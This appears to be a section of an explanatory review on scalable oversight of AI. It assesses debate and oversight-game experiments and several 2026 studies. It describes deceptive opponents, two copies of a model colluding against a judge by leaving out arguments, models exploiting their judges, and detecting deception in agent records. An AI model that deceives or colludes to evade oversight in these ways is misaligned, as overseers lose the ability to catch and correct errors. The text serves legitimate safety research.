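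The main debate curve uses just 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions. A judge whose true accuracy is 70% could easily score 60% or 80% on so few questions. More capable judges may also have known more of the answers beforehand, in which case the rising curve partly measures knowledge instead of skill at weighing arguments. The same pattern appeared on three other sets of 20 questions. One set was about stories the judges couldn't read, so prior knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation.

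The models in these experiments played only single contests, and the researchers estimated a chain's chance of success by multiplying the results as if each step were independent. In the two-step example, where each step succeeds 76% of the time, the chain could succeed up to 76% of the time if both steps tended to fail in the same cases, or as little as 52% if they failed in different cases. Multiplying could therefore underestimate the chain's chance of success if the steps tend to fail in the same cases, provided the chances at each step are right.

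A more serious worry is that those chances may change from one step to the next. The formula assumes that a model that passes its test will do its best as the next overseer, but a model with a subtle flaw might pass and then overlook the same flaw in its successor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could increase or reduce errors, and that their games can't show which.

The opponents were also deceptive only because they were instructed to be. Training could make them better at deception, as it did in the experiments where models learned to exploit their judges. The researchers accept that they may have underestimated a truly hostile model.

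Debate is also weaker if the same untrusted system plays both debaters. The flat slope depends on the honest debater trying to win. Two copies could collude to make the judge choose the wrong answer by having the honest side leave out its best argument, and greater ability might help them hide this. Rewarding each debater only for beating the other is meant to prevent collusion, but the models in these games were told to compete without being trained to. The researchers suggest adding more Mafia players to study collusion in that game, though they didn't try it.

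### Evidence from 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated the four games with newer models. Other studies have measured what happens as a gap widens, and their results vary with the task and the method.

The clearest support for the idea that oversight succeeds less often as the gap widens comes from *FormalJudge* (2026), which tested whether AI judges could spot deception in records of AI agents' actions. The judges and agents were Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, paired in all 16 combinations. Each test used 200 deceptive and 200 honest records. Ordinary judges became much less accurate as the agents got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones.

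A change of method almost removed this decline. The judge model only had to extract simple facts from the record, and a logic program then worked out whether those facts broke the rules. Accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters and the agent had 72 billion. This resembles the dispute over 1,024 steps, in which the judge also had to make only one simple check. But the method works only if someone can write down in advance what counts as deception and the relevant facts are simple enough for a weak model to extract, and a subtle error in a scientific argument may meet neither condition.

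*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's disagreement with another model's answer as a sign that the answer was wrong, and found that the size of the gap between the models often predicted very little about how well this worked. On open trivia questions, the method worked better when the checking model was more capable, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.12 on multiple-choice knowledge questions and −0.22 on school maths, and neither differed detectably from zero. Judging by the p-values, each test probably included only 12 to 15 pairs of models, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

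On the multiple-choice questions, the best checkers were models of the same size from different families. A single rating for general ability can't measure that kind of advantage, or whether a critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's advantage at this is a better guide to when debate helps.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that oversight improved as models grew larger. Its method uses an automatic lie detector to decide which of a model's answers need expensive review during training. With a detector that catches 99% of lies at every model size, undetected deception fell from 34% for models with 1 billion parameters to 14% for models with 405 billion. This shows that larger models can be easier to oversee if detectors continue to catch lies at this rate, but not whether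 they will.

All the overseers in the four games were AI models, so the curves don't show where a person would fall on them. The games also didn't test how doing online research affects people's judgment. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people assess an AI system's answers and found that online research made them more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. Neither of the two simple procedures the researchers tried had an overall advantage. The researchers recommend checking whether a procedure beats simply accepting the model's answer, and whether it still does so with harder problems and more capable models. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time, a human judge who is right 80% of the time would make the results worse.
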